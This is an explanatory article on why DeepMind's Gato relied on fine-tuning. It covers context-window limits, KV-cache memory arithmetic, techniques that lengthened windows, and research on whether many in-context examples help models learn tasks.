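After Gato's release, Nando de Freitas, one of its developers, tweeted "The game is over!" and argued that reaching human-level AI was now mostly a matter of making such models bigger. *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) contrasts this with the view of Jacob Andreas, a language and AI researcher at MIT, who accepted that Gato can do many things but thought AI was still far from adapting to tasks unlike those it had trained on. Two of de Freitas's co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to make a prediction.

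Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, examined the experiments in more detail, while admitting to playing devil's advocate. On Sourbut's reading, fine-tuning is fast when the pretraining data contains close relatives of the new task, slow when it does not, and worse than training from scratch when the pretraining data is a distraction. Gato would then be no more general than the collection of specialists it imitated. Sourbut also thought that a claim about general ability needs more than four held-out tasks, and probably more than one held-out Atari game.

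Most of the results fit this reading, but the cartpole result fits less neatly because adding unrelated domains to the related one improved the outcome. The stacking tests point the other way, and there are too few tasks to tell which result is typical. This dispute is about what pretraining contributes to fine-tuning. The held-out experiments did not address the separate question of whether Gato could learn a task from its context, with its weights unchanged.

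### The argument for fine-tuning

Reed and colleagues had already explained in their preprint why they fine-tuned Gato. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Ideally, a model like Gato could learn a new task from demonstrations in its prompt.
2. Demonstrations of control tasks are extremely long once they have become tokens.
3. The memory of the chips limits how many tokens the model can attend to.
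4. The prompt therefore can't contain enough of a demonstration to teach the task.
5. So the way to give Gato a new task is to fine-tune it on demonstrations.

The claims about length and memory are sound, since a single camera image can take more than a hundred tokens and attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length. The claim that Gato could ideally learn from its prompt was reasonable in 2022, given GPT-3's results with text, but nobody had shown it for a model like Gato. If it is false, a longer context window would not have helped.

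Whether the context window is too short depends on the task. Cartpole and assembly use short lists of numbers instead of images, so the window covers many more timesteps than it does for robot tasks with camera images. Even for Atari, Sourbut estimated that the window held about 50 frames, and DeepMind's older Atari networks chose their moves from the latest four. Reed and colleagues say that the prompt has to be "informative-enough", but they do not define or measure this. If context length was the obstacle, a prompt should have helped most on tasks like cartpole.

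The preprint did not test prompting on new tasks. Reed and colleagues added a test in the version they published that November, in a new section on limitations. In early evaluations on new environments, they found no significant improvement from a prompt over no prompt, and different ways of building the prompt made very little difference to performance. They attributed this to the short context window. They gave no scores and did not name the environments, so a reader cannot check whether cartpole was among them.

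A prompt could fail to help for two reasons. Either too little of the demonstration fit into the window, or Gato could not have learned from a demonstration however much of it fit. Distinguishing between them would require training the same network on the same data with several window lengths and checking whether prompts help more as the window grows. Reed and colleagues never lengthened the window, which is understandable because one pretraining run took four days on 256 of Google's AI chips and a longer window would have required more computation. But they could have run a less demanding check with the existing Gato by comparing how much prompts helped on tasks with short timesteps and on tasks with long ones. Their explanation may well be right, but it is an inference.

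Speed, as well as memory, ruled out prompting on the real arm. The arm takes a new command 20 times a second, and to keep up, Reed and colleagues cut the context length to 1, presumably one timestep. Gato still ran about a hundredth of a second late. A context that short could not hold a demonstration, so the real blue-on-green test could only test fine-tuning.

Early readers of the preprint disagreed about what Gato could learn while running. In *“A Generalist Agent”: New DeepMind Publication*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a model with frozen weights can still learn at run time, and noted that Gato had trained on some tasks designed to encourage this. Another replied that Gato's sequence was too short for it to retain anything learned that way for long. Both could be right, but neither had results to go on, because the section on limitations did not exist yet.

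### Other reasons a prompt might fail

A rival explanation is that Gato learned to use prompts only to identify which training task to perform. Picking one task out of 604 takes less than ten bits of information, which a few timesteps can easily supply, and the skill itself could stay in the weights. Gato may therefore have had no reason to learn how to pick up a new skill from a prompt. Shown a demonstration of a new task, it would then fall back on the most similar task from training. The examples in GPT-3's prompts raised the same doubt.

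Sourbut guessed something similar, that Gato recognizes each domain and task by a characteristic signature in its input and then handles them more or less separately. The November version of the Gato paper includes an analysis that fits this guess. Reed and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, halfway through its layers, on 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks. Episodes of the same task clustered together, and related tasks were close to each other. Cartpole swing-up, which Gato had never trained on, was next to another task from the same suite. This is weak evidence for the guess, because any network that can do many tasks probably has to sort its input in a similar way.

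Later work suggests that in-context learning depends heavily on the make-up of the training sequences. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) gave two transformers one demonstration of a new dungeon game. The one trained on sequences of several episodes scored 0.780, while the one trained on single episodes scored -0.323. Three quarters of Gato's training sequences had no prompt, so it was closer to the single-episode transformer. Yet GEN-1.5 learns from prompts even though Generalist AI did not explicitly train it to, so specially arranged sequences are not always necessary.

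Gato's training may also have had too little variety, despite the number of tasks. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 are levels of DM Lab. Another 110 are versions of the DeepMind Control Suite that reuse the same simulated bodies, varying the input (sensor readings or camera images) or the bodies' joints and sizes. A further 38 are made by removing limbs from three walking and hopping bodies. In most of the DM Lab levels, the map hardly changes between episodes. A network can memorise a task like that and use the prompt only to identify it. Web text is far more varied, so a model trained on it keeps encountering small tasks it could not have memorised.

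The remaining possible explanation is Gato's size. In GPT-3's tests, larger models tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt, and Gato was about as big as the smaller models in that series. Larger versions of Gato also needed fewer episodes for fine-tuning, though this is only indirect evidence about prompting. On the other hand, Raparthy and colleagues got their results on new dungeon games with a network of 100 million weights, less than a tenth of Gato's size. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) also reports relatively small networks that look up relevant examples to adapt to unseen environments without fine-tuning. But these networks trained on a much narrower range of tasks than Gato did, so a model that also has to caption photographs and play Atari may still need to be bigger.

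## Why the context window is limited and what a demonstration costs

Reed and colleagues attributed Gato's short context window to the memory of their chips and the resources attention requires. Their figures for the network and its training data are detailed enough to check both claims and to calculate how far the window fell short of holding a single demonstration.

### How attention compares tokens

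Inside a transformer, a long list of numbers represents each token, and every layer of the network updates that list. Attention is the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer first computes three shorter lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of an earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how relevant that earlier token is. After scoring every earlier token, the layer turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses the shares to mix the values. *KVSeal* (2026) writes the whole operation as

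$$o=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $q$ is the current query, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values so far, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. This is how a demonstration in the window can affect a robot's next movement. If the camera now shows the blue block just above the green one, the tokens from the same moment in the demonstration may get large shares, and with them comes information about what the gripper did next.

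Each layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Gato has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Each head compares the first token only with itself, the second with itself and the first, and the last of $n$ tokens with all $n$, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. For Gato's 1,024 tokens, that is about 525,000 per head. Doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples the number.

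The rest of the network does the same amount of arithmetic per token at any sequence length, so the quadratic growth of attention matters only in long sequences. Singh (2026) estimates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, plus, in each head, four operations times the key length for every token it attends to. For Gato, attention overtakes the rest of the network at about 12,000 tokens. Within its window of 1,024 tokens, attention accounts for only about 4% of the arithmetic, so the window could have been several times longer before attention took up most of it.

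### Stored keys and values

A model in use writes its output one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes for a sequence of $n$ tokens is

$$M = 2\,L\,H\,d\,b\,n,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads that store their own keys and values, $d$ the length of each key or value, and $b$ the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Memory therefore grows in proportion to length, and only the arithmetic grows with the square.

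With 24 layers, 16 heads, keys of length 128 and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), Gato's cache takes up 196,608 bytes per token. That is about 0.2 GB for its full window, compared with 2.4 GB for its weights at the same precision. In larger models with longer contexts, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. The weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB, but its cache takes up about 64 GB at 128,000 tokens, according to the survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

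Reading the cache also takes time. Singh gives the example of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte from memory. Attention to stored tokens does only about one operation per byte fetched, so the processor is mostly idle while the model writes its answer. Users served at the same time can share each read of the weights, but not of the caches, because each conversation has its own.

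With the cache, however, the model has to process a demonstration in full only once. The model then compares each new token with the stored keys, so the computation for one more action grows in proportion to the length of the demonstration, not its square. Every later request that begins with the same demonstration can reuse the cache. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million if they are already in the cache.

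### Lengths the model has practised

Even with enough memory and a fast chip, a user could not just feed Gato a longer sequence. Attention by itself ignores order, because mixing the same values in the same proportions gives the same result in any arrangement. Transformers therefore add position encodings, which are numbers that mark where each token stands. In the simplest scheme, the network learns a separate set of numbers for each position, so a model that has learned 2,048 sets has no encoding for position 2,049.

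Gato has one encoding for an image patch's position within its image and another for an observation token's position within its timestep. All action tokens share a single encoding. None of these encodings indicates a timestep's place in the sequence, so a longer sequence would not have needed a larger encoding table. Some information about order was still available to the network, because each token attends only to earlier ones.

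Gato's training limited the length of context it could handle. Episodes were usually too long for the window, so Reed and colleagues trained it on random 1,024-token stretches of them. Training therefore never required the network to relate two moments further apart than that. The added Transformer-XL memory reached slightly further back, but Gato was not trained with it.

Training on longer stretches would have taken a lot of memory, because a chip has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until it has worked backwards through them to compute how to adjust the weights. Each training step used 512 sequences spread over 256 chips, so each chip handled two sequences, or 2,048 tokens.

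### Tokens per demonstration

Reed and colleagues list the number of episodes and tokens in each of their control datasets. Dividing tokens by episodes gives the average episode length, which exceeds Gato's context window in every dataset.

| Training data | Tokens per episode | Gato windows needed |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen (16 generated arcade-style games) | 2,800 | 2.7 |
| BabyAI | 4,900 | 4.8 |
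| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 11,000 | 11 |
| DM Lab | 11,800 | 12 |
| Atari, both sets | 19,900 | 19 |
| DM Manipulation Playground | 23,000 | 22 |
| Control Suite, randomised bodies | 30,000 | 29 |
| Meta-World | 35,800 | 35 |
| Control Suite, sensor readings | 57,000 | 56 |
| Block stacking, real arm | 62,400 | 61 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 63,000 | 62 |
| Control Suite, camera images | 73,200 | 71 |
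| Modular RL (bodies with limbs removed) | 82,600 | 81 |
| Playroom (a simulated 3D room) | 142,300 | 139 |

Each episode on the real arm lasts 20 seconds and has 400 timesteps of about 156 tokens each. Two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels take up 128 of those tokens, and the joint angles, gripper position, separator and action take up the remaining 28 or so. A window of 1,024 tokens holds about six and a half timesteps, or a third of a second, so the default prompt would have shown the arm just starting to move. Each new timestep adds another 156 tokens, so without the extra memory the model would have lost the whole prompt after seven steps of its own.

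Atari games have smaller images and no joint angles, but an average episode still fills 19 windows, or almost a thousand frames by Sourbut's estimate of 50 frames per window. Meta-World episodes contain no images, but they are nearly twice as long in tokens as the Atari ones. Short lists of numbers take few tokens per timestep, but an episode can have a great many timesteps. Episode length also varies within each dataset. The Control Suite's average of 57,000 tokens includes bodies with many joints, and Cartpole episodes are probably much shorter because they describe only a cart and a pole. Even so, a whole demonstration would have fit in Gato's prompt for very few of its tasks. Procgen has the shortest episodes, and it is the only dataset where a prompt could usually have held even a third of a demonstration.

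A text example takes far fewer tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so a 30-word film review with a label at the end takes up about 50 tokens. Twenty such examples would fit in Gato's window. At the same rate, one demonstration of a robot stacking one block on another takes as many tokens as a text of 37,000 to 50,000 words, the length of a short novel.

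Much of this length comes from repetition, because images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost the same. Gato's prompt could have held six timesteps spread over the whole 20 seconds, about one every three seconds, but it would have left out nearly all the actions in between. Even with only two timesteps per second, a demonstration would need about 6,200 tokens, or six context windows.

### One stacking demonstration in Gato's window

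Gato would have needed a window 61 times as long to hold a full stacking episode. The number of comparisons in each head would have grown about 3,700-fold, from 525,000 to 1.9 billion. Total arithmetic would have grown much less, because the rest of the network does the same work per token whatever the window length. By Singh's counts, processing the whole episode would take about 210 times as much arithmetic as processing one full window, or about 3.5 times as much per token.

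The stored keys and values would have taken 12.3 GB at 16-bit precision. Gato ran on the robot's Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card whose 24 GB of memory would have held both this cache and the weights. Memory was a much tighter limit during training, where one stacking episode has 30 times as many tokens as each chip processed per step.

Gato was also too slow for the real arm, missing its 50-millisecond deadline even with its context cut to a single timestep. Reed and colleagues had already trained it to produce all the numbers of a robot action in one pass, instead of one by one as in other tasks. The card's memory delivers just under 1,000 GB a second, so reading 12.3 GB of keys and values would have added at least 13 milliseconds to each command, before any arithmetic.

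### How windows grew to a million tokens

Several improvements lengthened the context window, each by removing a different obstacle. The simplest avoids storing the full table of attention scores. A straightforward program writes out the score of every token against every other before it mixes the values. For one stacking episode, that table would take up 7.8 GB per head, or 125 GB for the 16 heads in one of Gato's layers. FlashAttention, which came out in the same month as Gato, works through the table in small blocks, keeping a running total of the scores and correcting the partial result as it goes. It gives exactly the same answer with the same number of comparisons, but the memory needed no longer grows with the square of the length. *KVSeal* points out that the stored keys and values remain, and that attention still has to read them.

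Splitting a sequence across chips allows it to be longer than one chip's memory could hold. In RingAttention, a method from 2023, each chip holds one stretch of the sequence and passes its keys and values around a ring of chips until each stretch has been compared with all the earlier ones. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang et al., 2026) describes highly optimised versions of this approach as the state of the art for long contexts. At Gato's 2,048 tokens per chip, a ring of 31 chips could have trained on a complete stacking episode, and all 256 chips could have handled eight episodes at a time. Ignoring the time the chips spend passing data, the extra arithmetic would have lengthened a four-day training run to about two weeks. Each training step would also have used eight whole episodes instead of Gato's 512 varied excerpts, which may have made training less stable. This suggests that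 the memory limit of 2022 came largely from the methods available then, since a later team with the same chips could have trained on whole demonstrations.

A longer window also needs position encodings that work at the new length. Many current models use rotary encodings, which treat the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a pair turns by $\theta$ per position, the score between tokens at positions $p$ and $r$ depends on $(p-r)\theta$, and so on the distance between them. Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. At distances longer than those in training, the slow pairs reach angles that are new to the network. Developers can fix this by rescaling, or dividing the position by some factor before the rotation. Dividing by 16 gives position 128,000 the angles that position 8,000 had before. It also reduces the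 difference in angle between neighbouring tokens, which makes their order harder to tell. LongRoPE, which Seeger and colleagues cite, searches for a separate factor for each pair and lengthens the window in several stages, with further training.

Newer models store less in the cache for each token. In grouped-query attention, several heads use different queries but share one set of keys and values. Singh calculates that Llama-3-70B, in which eight heads share each set, stores 327,680 bytes per token. That is less than twice as much as Gato, although Llama-3-70B has about 60 times as many weights. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed version of the keys and values and needs only 69,120 bytes. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model described in *Minima-KV* (2026), uses full attention in only one layer out of four and keeps a summary of fixed size in the others. Its cache needs 65,536 bytes per token, a third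 of Gato's, so one stacking episode would need 4.1 GB. With all these designs, the cache still grows in proportion to length, only more slowly. Llama-3-70B would need 328 GB for a million tokens, more than four H100s can hold. Storing the numbers less precisely saves more memory, but Singh finds that simple ways of doing this lose quality quickly below 4 bits per number.

Sparse attention cuts the number of comparisons by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Seeger and colleagues study the kind that uses a fixed-size cache and overwrites parts of it when it is full. One well-known rule, H2O, discards the stored tokens that have received the least total attention so far. Memory use then stays constant however long the input, but discarded tokens cannot be recovered. This can be a serious problem for demonstrations. StreamingLLM's rule, which keeps only the first few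 tokens and the most recent ones, would discard most of a demonstration at the start of the prompt as the robot's own observations came in. Singh warns that when a task may depend on any part of the input, performance falls abruptly once the cache is too small.

DeepSeek's sparse attention keeps the complete cache and selects from it at each step, so it reduces memory reads and arithmetic but not storage. The model has to train with this method from the beginning. Training matters for fixed-size caches too. Seeger and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with a particular rule for discarding tokens often did much better under that rule than models fine-tuned with full attention.

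### The 2022 argument at today's lengths

Context windows of about a million tokens are now standard among the leading commercial models, including cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same window for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose input price starts at $0.10 per million tokens, as for Fable 5.2. The older Claude Opus 4.1 accepts 200,000 tokens. OpenAI limits the input for GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 tokens of the window. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a window of up to a million tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Among open models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* has a window of up to 256,000 tokens.

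| Model | Tokens of input | Real stacking episodes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1,024 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 256,000 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 922,000 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 16 |

The robot's current attempt takes up one of the places, so Gemma could keep three demonstrations in context throughout and Claude about fifteen. These counts assume that every model divides images and sensor readings into tokens as Gato did. Other models convert images differently, and a developer who sent fewer frames could fit many more episodes. A model may not make good use of so much input, although GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of finding eight planted items in 512,000 to a million tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison notes.

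Demonstrations are as long as they were in 2022, but models can now attend to far more tokens. In 2022 the prompt could hold less than 2% of one stacking episode. Now it can hold ten complete episodes, which total 624,000 tokens, and still leave room for the robot's own attempt. When fine-tuned on unfamiliar block shapes, Gato also needed ten episodes to match the specialist. At least for a task like that, the examples needed for fine-tuning would now fit in the prompt.

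The blue-on-green test used 500 demonstrations, or about 31 million tokens, which is about thirty times the largest of these windows. If the developer keeps only two timesteps per second, the demonstrations are still three times too long for that window. So the old argument still applies when a task needs hundreds of demonstrations.

It also applies in part wherever the model has to answer quickly. The models with million-token windows run in data centres, and a reply usually takes far longer than the twentieth of a second that Gato's arm allowed. Sending GPT-6 Astra one stacking demonstration at each of an episode's 400 timesteps would also cost about $25 at the cached rate for the demonstration alone, for 20 seconds of movement. OpenAI doubles the input price above 272,000 tokens, or just over four stacking episodes. A smaller model on the robot itself would avoid both the network delay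 and the fee. With a cache as compact as Qwen3.6-27B's, the RTX 3090 could read one stored demonstration in about 4 milliseconds, compared with 13 for Gato's design. That is less than a tenth of the time available for each command, and most of the remaining time would go to running the network.

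## Whether more examples in a long context help

A current context window can hold ten recordings of a robot stacking blocks, or thousands of short text examples. This capacity reduces the need for fine-tuning only if a model learns more from many examples than from a few. On some tasks it does, but performance often stops improving long before the window is full, and sometimes it gets worse as more examples are added.

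### Hundreds of examples

Researchers tried long lists of examples before million-token windows existed. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) reports tests with up to 2,000 examples on models with 350 million weights. One of them, OPT-350M, did best with a single example on six of ten datasets, and with 80 or fewer on the other four. When a task had many possible answers, a small window could not hold enough examples to cover them. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, addressed this by looking up similar examples for each question, so the model saw only some of the possible answers each time.

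Agarwal and colleagues ran the first large systematic test in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), giving Google's Gemini 1.5 hundreds of examples. According to Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), this improved on few-shot prompting in both classification and text generation. Their own study used open models, including versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens.

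One of the tasks, Banking-77, is to sort messages from bank customers into 77 intents, such as a lost card or a failed top-up. An example takes up about 27 tokens, so the smallest window holds about 150 examples, or two per intent, and the largest, at 80,000 tokens, holds nearly 3,000. With randomly chosen examples, the best accuracy was 56.4% for the smallest window, 82.4% for the middle one and 88.1% for the largest. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, the figures were 60.9%, 84.4% and 89.3%. The versions with longer windows had also had extra training, which could explain part of the difference. But the 80,000-token model gained 37 points on average across five datasets when the number of examples went from 10 to 1,000, with only the prompt changed.

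This is good evidence that a short window can hold a model back, though the task favours adding examples because each one is short and there are many labels to learn. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, accuracy levelled off fairly early. Part of the gain came from the models giving fewer labels that were not on the list.

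To find out what the extra examples contributed, Bertsch and colleagues divided the list into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two before it and the first block. The customer's message could still attend to every example. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to keep 95% of the performance, so the model gained little from comparing distant examples. They conclude that the model mostly uses attention to pick out the examples that resemble the current message. A thousand examples then help because they are more likely to include a close match.

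### Where the gains stop

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on nine of ten image datasets, while GPT-4o's gains were less steady. In a log-linear improvement, each doubling of the examples adds about the same number of points, so going from 500 examples to 1,000 helps only about as much as going from one to two.

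Other gains stop altogether as more examples are added. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Banking-77 rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per intent, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a larger Llama model improved until it had four worked solutions, then levelled off and got worse. In translation between languages, examples gave small but consistent gains.

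In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table gives the proportion of answers that exactly matched the correct one. A dash means the test ran out of memory.

| Task | No examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 0.203 | 0.541 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.667 |
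| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 0.169 | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.309 | 0.236 | – |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.456 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.581 | – |
| MathQA (maths word problems) | 0.012 | 0.350 | 0.483 | 0.232 | – |

QNLI and CoLA are yes-or-no tasks, so guessing should score about half. Without examples, the model scored far below that, probably because many of its answers were in the wrong form, so the first few examples mainly taught it how to answer. The drop on QNLI from 0.780 to 0.667 is harder to explain, since the model had seen many correctly formatted answers by then. Ou and colleagues were proposing a method for choosing the number of examples, so uneven results suit their argument, and tests on a single small model can't show how general the unevenness is.

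Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, suggest that the effect of adding examples depends on the kind of task. They compared classification with mathematics and detective-story questions, for which each example included a written chain of reasoning. Such an example can be about 30 times as long as one from Banking-77, so they stopped at 128 examples. Classification improved steadily with more examples. On the reasoning tasks, ordinary language models, including one with 70 billion weights, were erratic and often got worse.

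Models trained to reason before answering did better. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, though nearly all the gain came after the 64th example. On the detective stories it fell from 76.0% to 72.7%, which does not fit the consistent improvement Chung and colleagues describe for reasoning models. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories but stayed at about 76% on geometry.

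*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026) reports a similar reversal. Adding demonstrations improved accuracy at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

### Accepted length and effective length

A model's advertised context window is the length of text it accepts. Its effective context length is how much of that it uses well, which depends on the task. Ou and colleagues cite a study by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which models handled 64,000 tokens when they needed only the examples similar to the question, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to draw on all the examples.

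*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) estimates the effective length for translation into languages with little available text. The gains from extra examples levelled off between 16,000 and 66,000 tokens, less than 7% of the million-token limit. Gains can level off even when the model is still using the text, if later examples repeat earlier ones. Here, though, longer prompts covered more of the vocabulary, so there was still something to learn from them.

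Video models that accept more input do not necessarily learn better from it either. Seedance 2.5 accepts more reference files than Omni 1.1, but *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that Omni 1.1 improved more consistently as examples were added. With Seedance, the examples were more likely to interfere with each other.

A model may use a long window poorly because its training included relatively few pairs of tokens that are far apart. A training sequence of $W$ tokens contains $W-d$ pairs that are $d$ places apart. In a million-token sequence, 999,000 pairs are 1,000 places apart, but only 1,000 pairs are 999,000 places apart. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) cite this scarcity as a reason why a model's effective context length can be shorter than its advertised length. The scarcity most affects the examples at the start of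 a long prompt.

Another possible cause, which both Upasani and colleagues and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* suggest, is that attention becomes too thinly spread. In each attention head, the shares add up to 1, so every extra token competes with the useful ones. Suppose one stored token matters and scores higher than $n$ others by a margin $\Delta$, while those others all score the same. Its share is then

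$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}.$$

If the useful token's attention score is 9.2 higher than every other token's, it gets about half the attention among 10,000 others, 9% among 100,000 and 1% among a million. Real models have many attention heads and can learn larger gaps in score, so this calculation only shows why long prompts are harder.

Uzunoglu and colleagues mainly studied how the length of the training window changes what a model learns. They trained small language models on 10 billion tokens of long books, cut into pieces of between 512 and 32,768 tokens. Every version trained on the same text with the same number of weight updates. Without long prompts, scores on language understanding and general knowledge peaked at training windows of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. Models predicted the next token in ordinary text best when the training window was about 8,192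 tokens. The pattern was the same for models with 20 million to 750 million weights.

Their explanation is that a long context gives the model an alternative to remembering. To predict a character's name on page 300 of a novel, a model can store the name in its weights or read it on page 299. If page 299 is always in the window, training puts less pressure on the weights to store the name. They express this with a quantity $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$, the least information about the task that the weights must hold to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ with a window of $k$ tokens. For any longer window $m$,

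$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho)\le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho).$$

A model with a longer context window can ignore the extra tokens and behave exactly like a model with a shorter one, so it never needs to store more. This shows that a model with a longer window can get by with storing less, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong one. So training on long, informative contexts may make a model better at using examples in its prompt, but also more easily misled by bad ones. The pretraining results come from models far smaller than commercial ones, so the best window lengths may not carry over. But the long-context versions of two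 released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, also did worse than their short-context counterparts on ordinary zero-shot and few-shot tests.

### LMAct

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models on tasks much closer to Gato's than those involving bank customers' messages. The models received up to 512 complete episodes, and up to a million tokens, of an expert playing a game or controlling a simulated body. They then had to play a new episode from a different starting position, with no explanation of the task in the prompt. After each action, the new state was appended to the context, as it was for Gato. For the Atari game and the simulated cheetah, the expert recordings came from Gato's training data.

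The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and o1). Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw only one demonstration because of Anthropic's usage limits. Each score is an average over 100 episodes of at most 100 steps.

| Task | Effect of more demonstrations | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *Phoenix* (Atari) | One helped slightly, more did not | No better than random actions |
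| Chess against a very weak program | Little | Lost most games |
| Easy crosswords | Little, and two models got worse | Nearly all solved |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | o1-mini and o1-preview improved | Expert level |
| Walking to a target on a grid | Depended on how the grid was shown | Near perfect |
| Simulated running cheetah | One or two helped most models, more hurt | About half the expert's score |

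In *Phoenix*, holding down the fire button produces only one shot. The models tended to repeat their last action, so they fired less often than a player pressing buttons at random. In chess, they often chose illegal moves.

There were a few clear successes. o1-mini and o1-preview reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 demonstrations. The Gemini models improved steadily at the grid task with more demonstrations when the prompt gave positions as coordinates. But when the same grid was drawn in text characters, most models got worse with more demonstrations. Ruoss and colleagues call this decline "in-context interference" and leave its cause open. They also note that a better prompt might have raised the scores, so the scores are a lower limit on what the models could do.

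No rerun of LMAct with newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026, so its results describe models that are two years old. The closest successor, *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has 342 tasks in 37 games and control environments. Each task comes with only one to four short demonstration videos, so the benchmark does not test whether hundreds would help. The best of the 19 models, Seed-2.1-Pro, scored 54.4 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7. People scored 83.6 and random actions scored 14.0. The 19 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

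Fan and colleagues also compared results with and without the videos. When the prompt contained only basic written rules, the videos raised the scores of three of the four models tested, by at most 7.1 points. When the written rules were detailed, the benefit largely disappeared.

Models have become much better at control since LMAct. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts at simulated robot tasks, compared with 90.5% for human players. The model kept a record of the whole episode in context, including a video for the tasks that began with one. But its job was much easier than that of LMAct's models, because it only chose points for the arm to move to and a separate program planned the movement. The test shows that a current model can use a long visual record, but not that more demonstrations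 would help it.

### Why extra examples may add little

A model may fail to find the examples it needs. To test this, Ruoss and colleagues put one episode in the prompt and had the model play the same episode again, so it only had to copy the expert's actions. Every model except o1-mini did well. But because the prompt held only one episode, the test does not show that the models could find the right moment among hundreds. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on finding planted items in very long inputs suggests that the strongest current models can usually find a specific item, but recognising which of 500 similar game positions is relevant is harder.

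Bertsch and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can fail to use examples that are in its window. When they sorted 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label, the Llama 2 model with the 32,000-token window scored 25.7 points lower, even though the examples themselves were the same.

Examples can also be easy to find but add no new information. Upasani and colleagues suspect that scores plateau on Banking-77 because later examples mostly repeat a pattern that earlier ones established. A 200th game of tic-tac-toe may be similarly redundant. Redundancy can explain why scores stop rising, but not why they fall, unless the redundant examples also interfere.

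If redundancy is the problem, examples with new information should still help. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learn2Play Bench* with text games whose hidden rules contradict common sense. In one, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Each model played the same game 5 or 10 times with its weights unchanged. Between the first and last attempts, Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points when the prompt included the complete record of earlier attempts, and by 0.3 points when that record was deleted. Claude Opus 5's score rose by 11.4 points with the record and fell by 5.1 without it.

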